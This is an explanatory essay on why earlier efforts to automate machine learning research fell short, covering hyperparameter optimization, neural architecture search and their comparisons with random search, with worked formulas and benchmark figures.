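# Why earlier attempts to automate machine learning research underdelivered, and what that predicts

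## What automating machine learning research means, and how to judge whether it fell short

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs learn a skill from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Much of the research in the field is a search for better program designs, learning procedures and choices of examples. Since about 2012, researchers have tried to automate parts of that search, an effort called automated machine learning, or AutoML. *Automated Deep Learning* (Dong, Kedziora and colleagues, 2021) dates the modern era of AutoML from the 2013 appearance of Auto-WEKA, a tool that automatically picked a learning algorithm and its settings. The paper describes the field's ambition broadly, as removing the need for a human in every part of the work.

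Four lines of work have tried to automate machine learning research. Hyperparameter optimization tunes a fixed list of settings. Neural architecture search chooses the layout of a neural network. Program synthesis searches for the learning algorithm itself, written as code. Automated scientist projects try to cover the whole process from idea to finished paper. Each produced useful tools, but none automated the research as a whole. Explaining why requires a fairly exact picture of what the research consists of and some agreement on what counts as falling short.

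### A small image classifier

CIFAR-10 is a public collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, including ships, frogs and trucks. It is the usual practice material for researchers building programs that name what is in such a picture. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) used it for the experiment that brought architecture search to wide attention. This section takes most of its vocabulary from that experiment's set-up.

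The program is a neural network, a stack of layers that each do simple arithmetic on the output of the layer below. This arithmetic uses adjustable numbers called weights. Training means running pictures through the network and repeatedly adjusting the weights so that it makes fewer mistakes. Zoph and Le trained on 45,000 pictures and held back 5,000. The validation score is the share of those 5,000 that the trained network labels correctly. They used a separate test set only once, at the end, on the winning network.

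Hyperparameters are the choices that have to be made before training starts, such as the number of layers or the learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the weights. The architecture is the network's layout, meaning which layers it has, how large they are, and how they connect. Because the layout is also fixed before training, *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li, 2019) treats architecture search as a specialised kind of hyperparameter optimization.

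A candidate is one complete proposal, here a network design. An evaluation is the training run that gives a candidate its score. The search space is the set of all candidates a system can propose. In the basic version of Zoph and Le's experiment, the system trained 12,800 candidates from a far larger search space. For each layer, it chose the height, width and number of filters (small pattern detectors that slide across the picture), with four options for each. That makes 64 combinations per layer and about 10²⁷ designs for a 15-layer network, before counting the ways to connect the layers.

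Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, give the general form. Write λ for a candidate's settings and A_λ for the learning algorithm with those settings in place. The validation score is then

$$\Psi(\lambda) = \text{mean}_{x \in X^{\text{valid}}} \; L\big(x;\, A_\lambda(X^{\text{train}})\big)$$

Ψ(λ) is the average loss L (the penalty for a wrong answer) over the validation pictures, after training on the training pictures with λ. Lower values are better, unlike with accuracy. Ideally one would find the λ with the lowest Ψ in the entire space. In practice one runs a finite number of trials and keeps the best, so the critical step is choosing which trials to run.

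The score is also only an estimate. The variance formula in the same paper gives a standard error of about a third of a percentage point for a classifier that gets 94 percent of 5,000 pictures right. The best of several thousand such scores will be partly due to luck, so it will overstate the classifier's quality by an amount called selection noise.

### The research loop

Tuning this classifier is a small part of a researcher's work, which runs in a loop. The researcher chooses a question, such as whether image classifiers can do without one of their usual kinds of layer. They propose a candidate that would help answer it, and test it. Then they interpret the result, which is harder than reading off a number because a drop in accuracy may come from a bad idea or from a bug in the code. Finally they decide what to do next, which might be another variant, a larger test or a different question.

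For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers about their work, and they gave similar descriptions of a cycle of hypothesis, experiment and results. Coming up with hypotheses took them comparatively little time, while coding and debugging took a great deal, even for the senior researchers. A tool could therefore take over the tasks that fill most of a researcher's hours without helping to form the hypotheses that determine whether a project is worth doing.

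Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the job more finely, listing more than sixty tasks under six stages (Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze, Communicate). It rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Dividing the work into five steps is enough for the older projects, because most of them covered only the middle of the loop.

One of the five, "decide what comes next", can mean choosing the next candidate or choosing the next question, and a system may do only the first. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), a single agent, a language model that writes and runs code and reads the results, worked on one design problem for about ten weeks and roughly a hundred experiments. The agent chose and coded every change, then kept or reverted it according to the score. The two researchers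 wrote the brief, pointed out when progress had stalled, moved the work to harder data, and eventually stopped it.

One early project can illustrate each line of work. Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012), in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, built a statistical model of how a learning algorithm's settings affect its score and used it to pick the next settings to try. Zoph and Le trained one neural network to propose layouts for another. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, evolved short programs built from basic mathematical operations. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, used language models to generate ideas, edit code, run experiments, and then write and review the paper.

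| Project | Choose a question | Propose a candidate | Test it | Interpret the result | Decide what comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter optimization: Snoek and colleagues, 2012 | People | System, from a fixed list of settings | System | People | System, for the next settings only |
| Neural architecture search: Zoph and Le, 2016 | People | System, from a menu of layer options | System | People | System, for the next layouts only |
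| Program synthesis: Real and colleagues, 2020 | People | System, from 65 basic operations | System | People | System, for the next programs only |
| Automated scientist: Lu and colleagues, 2024 | People set the topic and starting code; system picks ideas within it | System | System | System writes it up; people check | System, within the topic |

The division of labour hardly changes over the eight years covered by the first three rows. The candidates grow from a handful of numbers to entire programs, but people still frame the problem and interpret the results. Karmaker, Hassan and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML to Date and Beyond*, found the same pattern in commercial and open-source tools for applied work. Data scientists still formulated the task and usually built the labelled training set by hand. They also summarised the findings and recommended what to do with them, which Karmaker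 and colleagues consider arguably the most important part of the job.

The last row differs from the others because the system enters every column, though it shares those at the edges of the loop with people. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that could write its own starting code. People still named the subfield and, for the papers they sent out to reviewers, picked the most promising outputs at each stage. The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) grades systems from L0, where people do everything, to L4, where AI completes research without them. It puts The AI Scientist at L2, where the AI executes and people verify.

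Even recent announcements keep to this division. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). The company defines this as handling "well-defined research tasks under human direction", so someone still has to define the tasks. It aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

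### Three gaps

An automated search can fall short for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. It helps to treat the shortfall as the sum of three gaps.

Let S(c) be the score candidate c would get in a full evaluation, the one researchers would run if computing and validation data cost nothing. Let W(c) be what the candidate is actually worth to them, expressed on the same scale. Call the best conceivable candidate c\*, the best one inside the search space c_A, and the one the search returned ĉ. Then

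$$S(c^*) - W(\hat{c}) = \underbrace{[S(c^*) - S(c_A)]}_{\text{narrow search space}} + \underbrace{[S(c_A) - S(\hat{c})]}_{\text{evaluation cost}} + \underbrace{[S(\hat{c}) - W(\hat{c})]}_{\text{missing judgment}}$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation holds by construction. Its use is in sorting.

A narrow search space can exclude designs better than any it contains. Every design in Zoph and Le's image experiment was a convolutional network, which is built from sliding filters, so the system could not have found a design without them on any budget. Real and colleagues object that human-designed components bias the results toward what people already know, and that building a good search space takes skilled work, so automation saves researchers less time than promised.

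Evaluation cost is the gap between the best available candidate and the one found within the budget. Researchers can occasionally measure it, as with NASBench-101, a fixed collection of small image classifiers trained in advance, so the best design in it is known. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports that this design reaches 94.18 percent test accuracy, while picking the winner among 2,000 randomly drawn and trained designs yields 93.66 percent on average, a gap of 0.52 percentage points. Evaluation cost also includes errors from cheap tests. If researchers want a design for large photographs, the full evaluation includes training on large photographs, and a trial on tiny ones is a proxy evaluation that they accept to save money. Selection noise, the error from scoring candidates on a limited number of images, is also part of evaluation cost. Using more validation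 images reduces this error, but retraining a design and scoring it on the same 5,000 images does not.

Missing judgment covers what even a perfect evaluation leaves out. A classifier may rank first on a benchmark even though nobody learns anything from it, or the question it answers no longer matters. People usually notice when a score stops reflecting the purpose of the research and correct for it, but a system that only maximises the score cannot. The term can also be negative, when a search happens to find something more valuable than its score suggests.

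When it is unclear why a project fell short, a thought experiment can separate the causes. If the project would have done better with unlimited computing and unlimited fresh validation data, that part of the shortfall came from limits on evaluation. If it would have improved further once it could propose anything at all, that part came from the narrow search space. Any shortfall that would still remain came from poor judgment.

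This decomposition has a precedent in learning theory. In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet split a trained model's error into three parts, which come from the limits of the function family, the limits of the data, and stopping the optimization early. They stress that reducing one part can increase another, and the same is true here. Widening the search space at a fixed budget reduces the loss from excluded candidates but increases the compute needed for evaluation. Real and colleagues, whose search space was about as wide as any tried before, estimate that acceptable programs for even a trivial task can be as rare as one in 10¹².

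Some causes of a shortfall can be measured better than others. The effect of evaluation's compute requirements can be measured where someone has trained every design in the search space. The loss from a narrow search space can at best be given a lower bound, and only after someone has found a better candidate outside it. The effect of missing judgment cannot be measured directly, so claims about it rest on examining what people did that the system did not.

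### Three yardsticks for "underdelivered"

Whether a project fell short depends on the standard used, and the obvious one is the project's own stated aim. Those aims became more ambitious over time. Snoek and colleagues called tuning a "black art" and wanted software to match or beat experts at it. Zoph and Le wanted to design good networks from scratch. Real and colleagues wanted to discover complete learning algorithms, and Lu and colleagues announced a framework for fully automatic scientific discovery. Judging projects by their own aims favors those with modest aims, which are easier to meet. It also gives different answers for a paper and for its field, because a tuning method may do all its inventors promised and still leave AutoML far from the ambition that Dong and colleagues describe.

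Comparing a method with random search is a stricter test. Random search draws candidates from the same space, uses the same budget, and keeps the best one, which the method then has to beat. Bergstra and Bengio proposed this as the natural standard for hyperparameter optimization. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) adds that both should get the same running time and, where possible, the same evaluation procedure, and says that many papers avoid the comparison.

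Random search is a stronger baseline than it sounds. According to *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, k random evaluations find, in expectation, a design in the top 100/k percent of the space. Two thousand evaluations should therefore reach the top 0.05 percent. But if people have filled the space with good designs, almost any draw will perform well, and Real and colleagues note that advanced methods in such spaces often beat random search only marginally. A narrow win may therefore mean that the search method is weak, or that the people who designed the space had already done the difficult work. This baseline does not carry over well to automated scientists, because nobody can draw research ideas uniformly at random. The nearest equivalent is to give the same language model the same budget without the elaborate software around it.

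The most demanding test is whether leading models later use what a search discovered, since the people who build the strongest systems have every reason to adopt something of real value. This test comes closest to what "automating research" suggests to an outsider, but it is slow, and companies do not publish everything about how they build their models. It can also undervalue a tool that saves thousands of researchers an afternoon each without changing any model's architecture.

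A project can fail one of these tests and pass another. ENAS, a leading architecture search method of 2018, achieved its purpose of producing competitive networks, but Li then found that random search with early stopping, which cuts off unpromising training runs, did at least as well on both standard benchmarks. AutoML-Zero is nearly the opposite case. Good programs are so rare in its search space that random search was unlikely to match its evolutionary search, but beating random search is no evidence that anyone would want to train a large model with the programs it found.

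## Hyperparameter optimization: tuning a fixed list of settings

Hyperparameter optimization has the narrowest search space of the four lines of work. A person lists the settings to tune and gives each a range. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the list might include the learning rate, the number of filters and the weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. Everything else stays fixed. The methods differ in how they choose combinations to test and in how much training each one gets.

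### Grids and random draws

Grid search tries every combination of a few values per setting, so the number of training runs grows exponentially with the number of settings. One earlier study, which Snoek and colleagues reused as a test problem, tuned three settings of a text model on a 6 × 6 × 8 grid, which took 288 runs. Ten settings with only three values each would take 59,049 runs.

Grids also waste most of those runs. Suppose a classifier has two settings and only the learning rate matters. A three-by-three grid tests only three learning rates in nine runs, while nine random draws test nine. Bergstra and Bengio found that only a few settings mattered on most of their data sets, but which ones mattered varied between data sets, so nobody could design the right grid in advance. They also compared random search with a careful mix of manual and grid search on a type of network with 32 settings.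 Random search did equally well on four of seven data sets and better on one.

The arithmetic of random search is simple. Call a candidate good if it lies in the best 5 percent of the search space. Each draw misses that region with probability 0.95, so the chance that sixty independent draws include at least one good candidate is

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.954$$

The number of settings does not appear in the formula, so random search can handle long lists. But the guarantee is relative to the space searched, and if the researcher picked poor ranges, even the top 5 percent of configurations may be poor. Aiming for a smaller top fraction also takes more draws, and a 95 percent chance of reaching the top 1 percent takes 299.

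### Bayesian optimization

Random search draws each candidate without using earlier results, so after forty runs in which every high learning rate failed, the forty-first draw is as likely as the first to have a high learning rate. Bayesian optimization uses the earlier runs to fit a statistical model that predicts the loss of any untried candidate and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. Snoek and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a model in which candidates with similar settings tend to have similar losses and uncertainty grows with distance from the tested candidates.

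A formula then turns the predictions into a choice. Let f(x_best) be the lowest loss so far, μ(x) the predicted loss of candidate x and σ(x) the standard deviation of that prediction. The expected improvement is the average amount by which x would beat the current best, counting zero whenever it fails to:

$$a_{\mathrm{EI}}(x) = \sigma(x)\,\big[\gamma(x)\,\Phi(\gamma(x)) + \phi(\gamma(x))\big], \qquad \gamma(x) = \frac{f(x_{\mathrm{best}}) - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}$$

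Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. The system trains the candidate with the highest value, adds the result to its data, refits the model and repeats.

Suppose the best classifier so far has an error rate of 20 percent. The model predicts 19 percent for candidate A, give or take 1 point, and 22 percent for candidate B, give or take 5. The expected improvement is about 1.08 points for A and 1.15 for B, so the system tests B, even though B will probably turn out worse than the current best. The method thus balances refining what already works against exploring regions it has barely tested.

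Fitting the model also requires choices. A Gaussian process over D settings has D + 3 hyperparameters, and Snoek and colleagues averaged over plausible values of them. They also rejected the usual assumption about how smoothly loss varies with the settings, which they considered unrealistic, and offered a version that maximises expected improvement per second, which favours candidates that train quickly.

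On CIFAR-10, the approach met its stated aim of matching or beating experts, but the gain was a few percentage points at most. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) lists published results for the network that Snoek and colleagues tuned, excluding any that enlarged the training set with mirrored or cropped photographs. The best human result was 18 percent error. Snoek and colleagues reported 15.0 percent, which Li and colleagues could not reproduce even after Snoek's team sent them the winning settings. Li and colleagues' own method reached 17.0 percent. Much better classifiers already existed, and Li and colleagues attribute those classifiers' lower error mainly to more complex models and to the altered photographs, neither of which was on the list of settings.

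### Stopping bad runs early

Li and colleagues attacked the cost of each trial. A network trains gradually, and a bad candidate often looks bad early on, so finishing every run wastes computing. Successive halving starts many candidates on a small training budget, discards the worst, gives the survivors more training and repeats. Despite the name, Li and colleagues usually keep the best third at each round. With 81 random candidates and a full training run of 81 units (a unit might be one pass over the training pictures), the schedule is:

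| Round | Candidates | Units of training each | Units spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The total is 405 units, or 297 if surviving candidates resume training instead of starting again. Training all 81 candidates fully would take 6,561 units.

The saving depends on early rankings roughly predicting final ones, and sometimes they don't. Jamieson's web article, also titled *Hyperband*, gives the standard counterexample of a low learning rate, which tends to look worse at first but may give the best final result. Hyperband hedges by running successive halving several times, discarding candidates more quickly in some runs than in others. In the 81-unit example, the most aggressive of its five runs follows the schedule above, and the most cautious trains five random candidates to the end. The five runs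 together test 128 candidates and use 1,701 units.

Li and colleagues found Hyperband more than 20 times faster than random search on three image collections, including CIFAR-10. Its advantage over Bayesian methods was less consistent, and on photographs of house numbers, a Bayesian optimizer with its own early-stopping rule did better. Others soon combined the two ideas, using a statistical model to choose the candidates and early stopping to limit how long each one trained. Jamieson had resisted this because he had doubts about Bayesian optimization, but he now says the combination works very well in practice.

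### Twice the budget

Those doubts came from a comparison on 117 data sets. Bayesian methods consistently ranked above random search, but when Jamieson looked at the error rates on a dozen of the data sets, no method clearly stood out. He and his colleagues then ran random search at double speed, and it beat the Bayesian methods. Benjamin Recht, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, made the objection widely known in two blog posts in 2016. Irpan (2017) summarises the posts and adds that although doubling the computing power costs money, buying machines can be easier than fitting a clever method into existing software.

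The test did not obviously disadvantage the Bayesian methods. The space had 110 hyperparameters but behaved as if it had about 15, and on more than half the data sets random search completed at least 200 evaluations, which Jamieson considers plenty for a Bayesian method to show an advantage. A later talk by Jamieson and Talwalkar (2026), *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, lists likely reasons for the weak results. The first ten to twenty evaluations are close to random because the model needs data before it can make predictions. The number of evaluations it needs also grows exponentially with the number of settings.

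Bayesian optimization researchers found the result puzzling. Ahmed, Shahriari and Schmidt (2016) contrasted it with the experience of practitioners, who often saw Bayesian optimization run much faster than random search, and asked when each method should perform better. A public contest in 2020, the Black-Box Optimization Challenge, gave a better answer. Teams submitted optimizers to tune standard machine learning models on problems the teams had not seen. According to *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (2021), 61 of the 65 teams beat random search. Random search would have needed 121 times as many trials to match the winner, and 3.7 times as many to match Hyperopt, a popular free package run with its default settings.

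The second number makes the disagreement look smaller, because a factor of 3.7 is not far from two and Hyperopt implements one of the methods that had done worse than random search run at double speed. Recht's objection seems roughly right about the tools most people could download at the time, but wrong about how good such tools could become.

A 121-fold difference in trials can still mean a small difference in accuracy. By the 100/k rule for random search, 121 times as many draws would move the expected result from the top 1 percent of the space to roughly the top 0.008 percent. If the best 1 percent of candidates all perform about equally well, users of the finished model will not notice the improvement. The organisers also supplied the search space for every problem, so the contest measured only how well an optimizer searched a list it was given.

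### What the tools delivered

The most complete product of this work was auto-sklearn, which Frank Hutter's group in Freiburg built on scikit-learn, a standard library of machine learning methods. Its list of settings included the choice of method. Given a table of data, it chose among 15 classifiers and 18 ways of preparing the data, tuned the settings of whatever it picked, and combined several of the resulting models. It also started its search from settings that had worked on similar data sets. Li and colleagues turned this feature off when they compared optimizers on the 117 data sets, to be fair to random search, so their result is only weak evidence about the full system.

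Hutter, Lindauer and colleagues (2026) report in *Thank You, and Farewell* that auto-sklearn finished in the top three in nine of the ten phases of the first ChaLearn AutoML Challenge, in 2015 and 2016, and won six. In the last two rounds it won both the fully automatic track and the one that allowed human adjustments. A successor won the second challenge, in 2017 and 2018, against 41 other systems. Early stopping also spread. Jamieson and Talwalkar list Amazon's and Microsoft's machine learning platforms, Weights & Biases (an experiment-tracking service) and scikit-learn among the places to try it.

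### Why researchers kept tuning by hand

Machine learning researchers were slow to adopt the cleverer methods. For *Survey of machine learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, Varoquaux and Xavier Bouthillier sent a questionnaire to authors at two leading conferences. Most of those who ran experiments had tuned their models, but almost half of these did it by hand, and most of the others used grid search. Only about 7 percent at one conference and 6 percent at the other used methods such as Bayesian optimization. Respondents typically tuned three to five settings with fewer than 50 training runs. Varoquaux thinks the high cost of training is the most likely reason. That may explain why they did so few runs, but it doesn't explain well why they chose grid search, which wastes more of a small number of runs than random search does.

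In *Practitioner Motives to Select Hyperparameter Optimization Methods*, Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues (2022) looked for other reasons why people were passing over the tools. They interviewed 20 practitioners and surveyed 71. Their team included Hutter and Marius Lindauer, who had spent years building these tools. Manual tuning was again the most common method, though Bayesian optimization came second. The sample was small and partly drawn from the team's own contacts, so the ranking may overstate how widely the tools are used.

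Some of the reasons were mundane problems that better software and changing habits can fix. Connecting an optimizer to a computing cluster takes extra code. Two academics used grid search because their readers already knew it, while Bayesian optimization would have needed a paragraph of explanation in a paper about something else.

Of those surveyed, 97 percent tuned to improve performance, but 69 percent also wanted to understand their model better, and for that they mainly worked by hand. Changing one setting, predicting the effect and checking it is a small experiment, and one interviewee explained that in a new area "we would like to understand step by step what is working". Another, who had altered a standard architecture, kept tuning by hand because nobody knew what problems to expect and doing so exposes mistakes sooner. A third wanted the model's output to vary smoothly, which was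 hard to express as a score.

Bergstra and Bengio had already named insight as a reason for manual tuning in 2012, and a decade of better optimizers had not removed that reason. An optimizer returns a good setting, but researchers often want to know why it is good, because that suggests what to try next. Hand tuning combines two steps of the research loop, testing a candidate and interpreting the result, and the software took over only the testing. People who adopted automated tools kept a similar role. All 16 users interviewed for *Whither AutoML?* (2021) mixed automatic and manual work, for instance by giving the tool hints or checking its output.

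### μTransfer

Large language models made direct tuning impractical, since nobody can afford sixty training runs when each occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Tuning a small model and copying its settings to the large one fails under the usual way of setting up a network, because the best learning rate changes as the layers get wider.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, worked out why and how to prevent it. Consider a neuron that adds up n inputs x_j, each multiplied by a weight W_j. One training step with Adam, the most common training procedure for such models, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of the network. These movements tend to line up with the inputs, so their effects add up instead of cancelling:

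$$\Delta h = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Delta W_j\, x_j \;\sim\; n\,\eta$$

A layer sixteen times as wide therefore changes its output about sixteen times as much per step, and a learning rate that suited the small model can ruin training for the large one. Making η proportional to 1/n fixes this for the inner layers, so going from width 256 to 4,096 means dividing their learning rate by 16. Similar rules cover the first and last layers and the size of the starting weights. With all these rules, the best settings stay nearly the same as the network widens, so researchers can tune a small model and carry the result over to a large one, a method called μTransfer.

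Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million weights and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model outperformed the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took 7 percent as much compute as training the large model once. The researchers still used random search to tune the small model. Some settings, such as those that guard against memorising the training data, do not transfer reliably.

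μTransfer saved compute by drawing on a theory of what happens to networks as their width goes to infinity. No optimizer of the period could have found this method, because an optimizer adjusts the values on a list, and μTransfer changed how those values should depend on the size of the network. For large models, it also reduced the compute needed for evaluation far more than a better choice of trials could have, because even a perfect optimizer has to train the large model at least a few times.

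According to Jamieson and Talwalkar, language model developers say they train several small models, enlarge the best ones and train them on more data, then repeat. This looks a lot like successive halving with model size as the budget, though Jamieson and Talwalkar say the practice arose independently of their work.

### The founders' own account

In August 2026 Hutter, Lindauer, Katharina Eggensperger and Matthias Feurer closed automl.org, the website that had represented their groups since 2014. They write that the field has outgrown a single laboratory's site and now has its own conference, textbooks and commercial products. They recall setting out to automate "the tedious, expert-dependent parts of machine learning", a more modest goal than automating research. They count the two ChaLearn victories as the results that mattered most. Their claim of success is fair for classification on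 ordinary tables of data.

The latest work they list under their software is TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table, it reads the labelled rows and predicts the missing labels without training a new model or searching for settings. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, its developers reported that on small classification tables it took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the strongest earlier methods tuned for four hours. Users have since downloaded it millions of times. Hutter co-founded Prior Labs, which works on such models, and the software firm SAP bought the company in 2026.

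## Neural architecture search: choosing among designs people had already outlined

Hyperparameter optimization mostly leaves a network's layout to people. Neural architecture search (NAS) automates the choice of layout, which is closer to what researchers do. Many advances in image classification before 2016 were new layouts. ResNet, for example, made much deeper networks trainable by introducing skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the next few layers and add it to their output. A system that could find layouts as important as ResNet would have automated a central part of the research.

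### A network that writes networks

In Zoph and Le's system, a network called the controller proposes each design as a string of choices, one layer after another. At each point it gives every option a probability and draws one, and the next choice depends on that draw. It also selects which earlier layers feed into each new one, so it can create skip connections.

The system then built the network and trained it for 50 passes over the training pictures. The reward R was the best validation accuracy from the last five passes, cubed. Cubing stretches the differences among good designs, since accuracies of 90 and 94 percent become rewards of 0.73 and 0.83. In its simplest form, the update to the controller's weights θ is

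$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(R-b)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log P(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1};\,\theta)$$

Here a_t is the choice at step t, η is the learning rate, and b is a running average of earlier scores. The update makes every choice in a design more likely if the design scores above b and less likely if it scores below. A single score cannot show which choices were responsible for it, so the controller learns this only by averaging over thousands of designs, each of which requires a training run.

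Zoph and Le therefore trained 800 networks at a time on 800 GPUs, the chips that do most machine learning work. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* reports that this took two weeks, but *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) reports 28 days, which would be 22,400 GPU-days.

The first search found a 15-layer network with a test error of 5.50 percent on CIFAR-10. For the next search, the two researchers placed two pooling layers, which shrink the image, at fixed depths. They also grouped the layers into blocks of three and gave the search smaller numbers of filters to choose from. This search found a 39-layer network with 4.47 percent error. The researchers then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which reduced the error to 3.65 percent.

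The best comparable human design, a DenseNet, had an error rate of 3.74 percent. The difference of 0.09 points is nine pictures in a test set of 10,000. A newer DenseNet had already reached 3.46 percent, though Zoph and Le considered that comparison inexact because the newer DenseNet used a space-saving technique that their network did not. Before they widened their network by hand, it had 7.1 million weights, and a DenseNet of almost the same size did better, with 4.10 percent error. The search roughly matched the best human designs, which was remarkable for a first attempt, but only with the help of the manual widening.

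### Repeated cells, evolution and mixtures

Searching for an entire network on large photographs would have taken far more computation, so Zoph and colleagues searched for small building blocks, called cells, and stacked copies of them. They used two types: normal cells, which keep the picture's height and width, and reduction cells, which halve both. Each cell consists of five blocks, and for each block the controller picks two inputs, an operation for each input, and a way to combine the results. The search ran on CIFAR-10 for four days using 500 GPUs. The team then stacked more copies of the winning cells and trained the resulting network, NASNet, on ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs.

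NASNet classified 82.7 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly. It tied with the best hand-designed network, which needed nearly twice as much arithmetic per picture, and beat the best formally published one by 1.2 points. A small version for phones reached 74.0 percent, about three points above hand-designed networks of similar cost. This result was more convincing than the first because the cells worked well on pictures the search had never used.

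*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018) replaced the controller with evolution. The system keeps a population of 100 cell designs. At each step it draws 25 at random, copies the best one, and changes a single operation or connection in the copy. It then trains the copy, adds it to the population and removes the oldest design, even if that design has the highest score. A design that scored well through luck therefore disappears unless its descendants also score well in their own training runs. All of those runs take computation, and the search used 3,150 GPU-days.

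Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS* (short for differentiable architecture search), avoided separate training runs almost entirely. In their cell, every possible connection between two points initially carries all the candidate operations at once, blended by adjustable numbers α:

$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o \in \mathcal{O}} \frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o' \in \mathcal{O}} \exp(\alpha_{o'})}\; o(x)$$

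The fraction, called a softmax, turns the α values into shares that add up to one. Three operations with α values of 1, 0 and −1 get shares of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Because a small change in α produces a small change in the output, the system can improve the design gradually, the same way it trains ordinary weights. It alternates between adjusting the weights on one half of the training pictures and α on the other. When Liu and colleagues adjusted both on the same pictures, the cells were worse than the best of a few random ones.

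At the end, the system keeps the two strongest incoming connections at each point, each with its strongest operation, and trains the resulting network from scratch. One search takes a day on one GPU. The team ran four searches, kept the best cell, and reached 2.76 percent error on CIFAR-10, against 2.55 percent for the best evolved cell, with several hundred times less compute than the evolutionary search had used.

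### What people decided before and after the search

Zoph and colleagues write that the overall layout of their networks was "manually predetermined", and they chose their 13 operations because they were common in published networks. DARTS kept most of these decisions.

| | Zoph and Le | NASNet | DARTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts that people supplied | Filter sizes and counts | 13 operations from published networks | 7 operations, plus "no connection" |
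| Layout that people fixed | A stack of filter layers, with pooling at set depths | The order of normal and reduction cells | The same, with two inputs to each point |
| What the search chose | Filters for each layer, and skip connections | Operations and wiring inside two cells | Operations and wiring inside two cells |
| What people added afterwards | 40 filters per layer, tuned training settings | Number of cells and filters, a new training technique | 20 cells instead of 8, more filters, several training techniques |

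Some of the restrictions made the search easier but had little to do with what makes a good network. *FX-DARTS* (2025), which tries to loosen them, notes that methods in this family always give cells of the same type the same wiring to stabilise the optimization. The search therefore largely excludes networks whose early and late layers work differently, apart from the reduction cells.

The training recipe in the last row can affect accuracy more than the search method does. In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) trained eight random designs from the DARTS search space under a series of recipes. Accuracy differed by more than 3 percentage points between the plainest recipe and the fullest, while the best of the eight search methods they tested improved on random designs by only 0.69 points on CIFAR-10. With the fullest recipe, one of the eight random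 designs reached 98.15 percent, a quarter of a point short of the record at the time.

The same thing happened with text. Zoph and Le had also searched for a cell to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of English text. Their best cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, compared with the previous best of 66.0. Perplexity is roughly the number of words the model is still choosing among, so lower is better. By 2018, other researchers had reached 58.8 with the LSTM, a cell designed by hand in 1997, by training it better.

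### Search against random designs

Papers on new search methods often reported beating random search, but the comparison was usually weak. ENAS used a single random design as its baseline, and DARTS used the best of 24 after short training runs. Li and Ameet Talwalkar gave random search a fairer budget. With early stopping, it could try more than 700 designs on CIFAR-10 in about the time they allowed DARTS, and the design it selected averaged 3.03 percent error. They then added weight sharing, a shortcut in which all candidates use one set of weights. This version reached 2.85 percent, against 2.78 percent for DARTS in their rerun.

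The remaining difference is about seven test images. Random search with weight sharing averaged 2.92 percent error over five repeats, so DARTS probably had a small advantage on images. On the Penn Treebank, random search scored a perplexity of 55.5 in one run and 56.5 in another, while DARTS scored 55.9, so which method did better depended on the run. A hand-designed model beat both with 54.4. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 architecture search papers from leading conferences in 2018 and 2019 and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly. All the papers that released code left out the random seeds, which fix the chance elements of a run.

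*Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Yu, Sciuto and colleagues, 2019) gave the search methods an easier test. It compared each method's output with a single random design, so the baseline involved no search, and repeated the whole experiment ten times. On CIFAR-10, the random designs averaged 96.48 percent accuracy, compared with 96.62 percent for DARTS, 96.76 percent for ENAS and 96.86 percent for a third method, NAO. On the Penn Treebank, the random designs did better on average than DARTS and NAO.

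They also ran the methods on NASBench-101, where the true score of all 423,624 designs is known. The best design that ENAS found in ten runs ranked about 97,000th. A random draw beats that rank 23 percent of the time, so the chance that ten random draws would all fail to beat it is

$$\left(1 - \frac{96{,}939}{423{,}624}\right)^{10} \approx 0.07$$

ENAS therefore had a 7 percent chance of beating ten random draws. The figure for DARTS was 24 percent and for NAO 62 percent.

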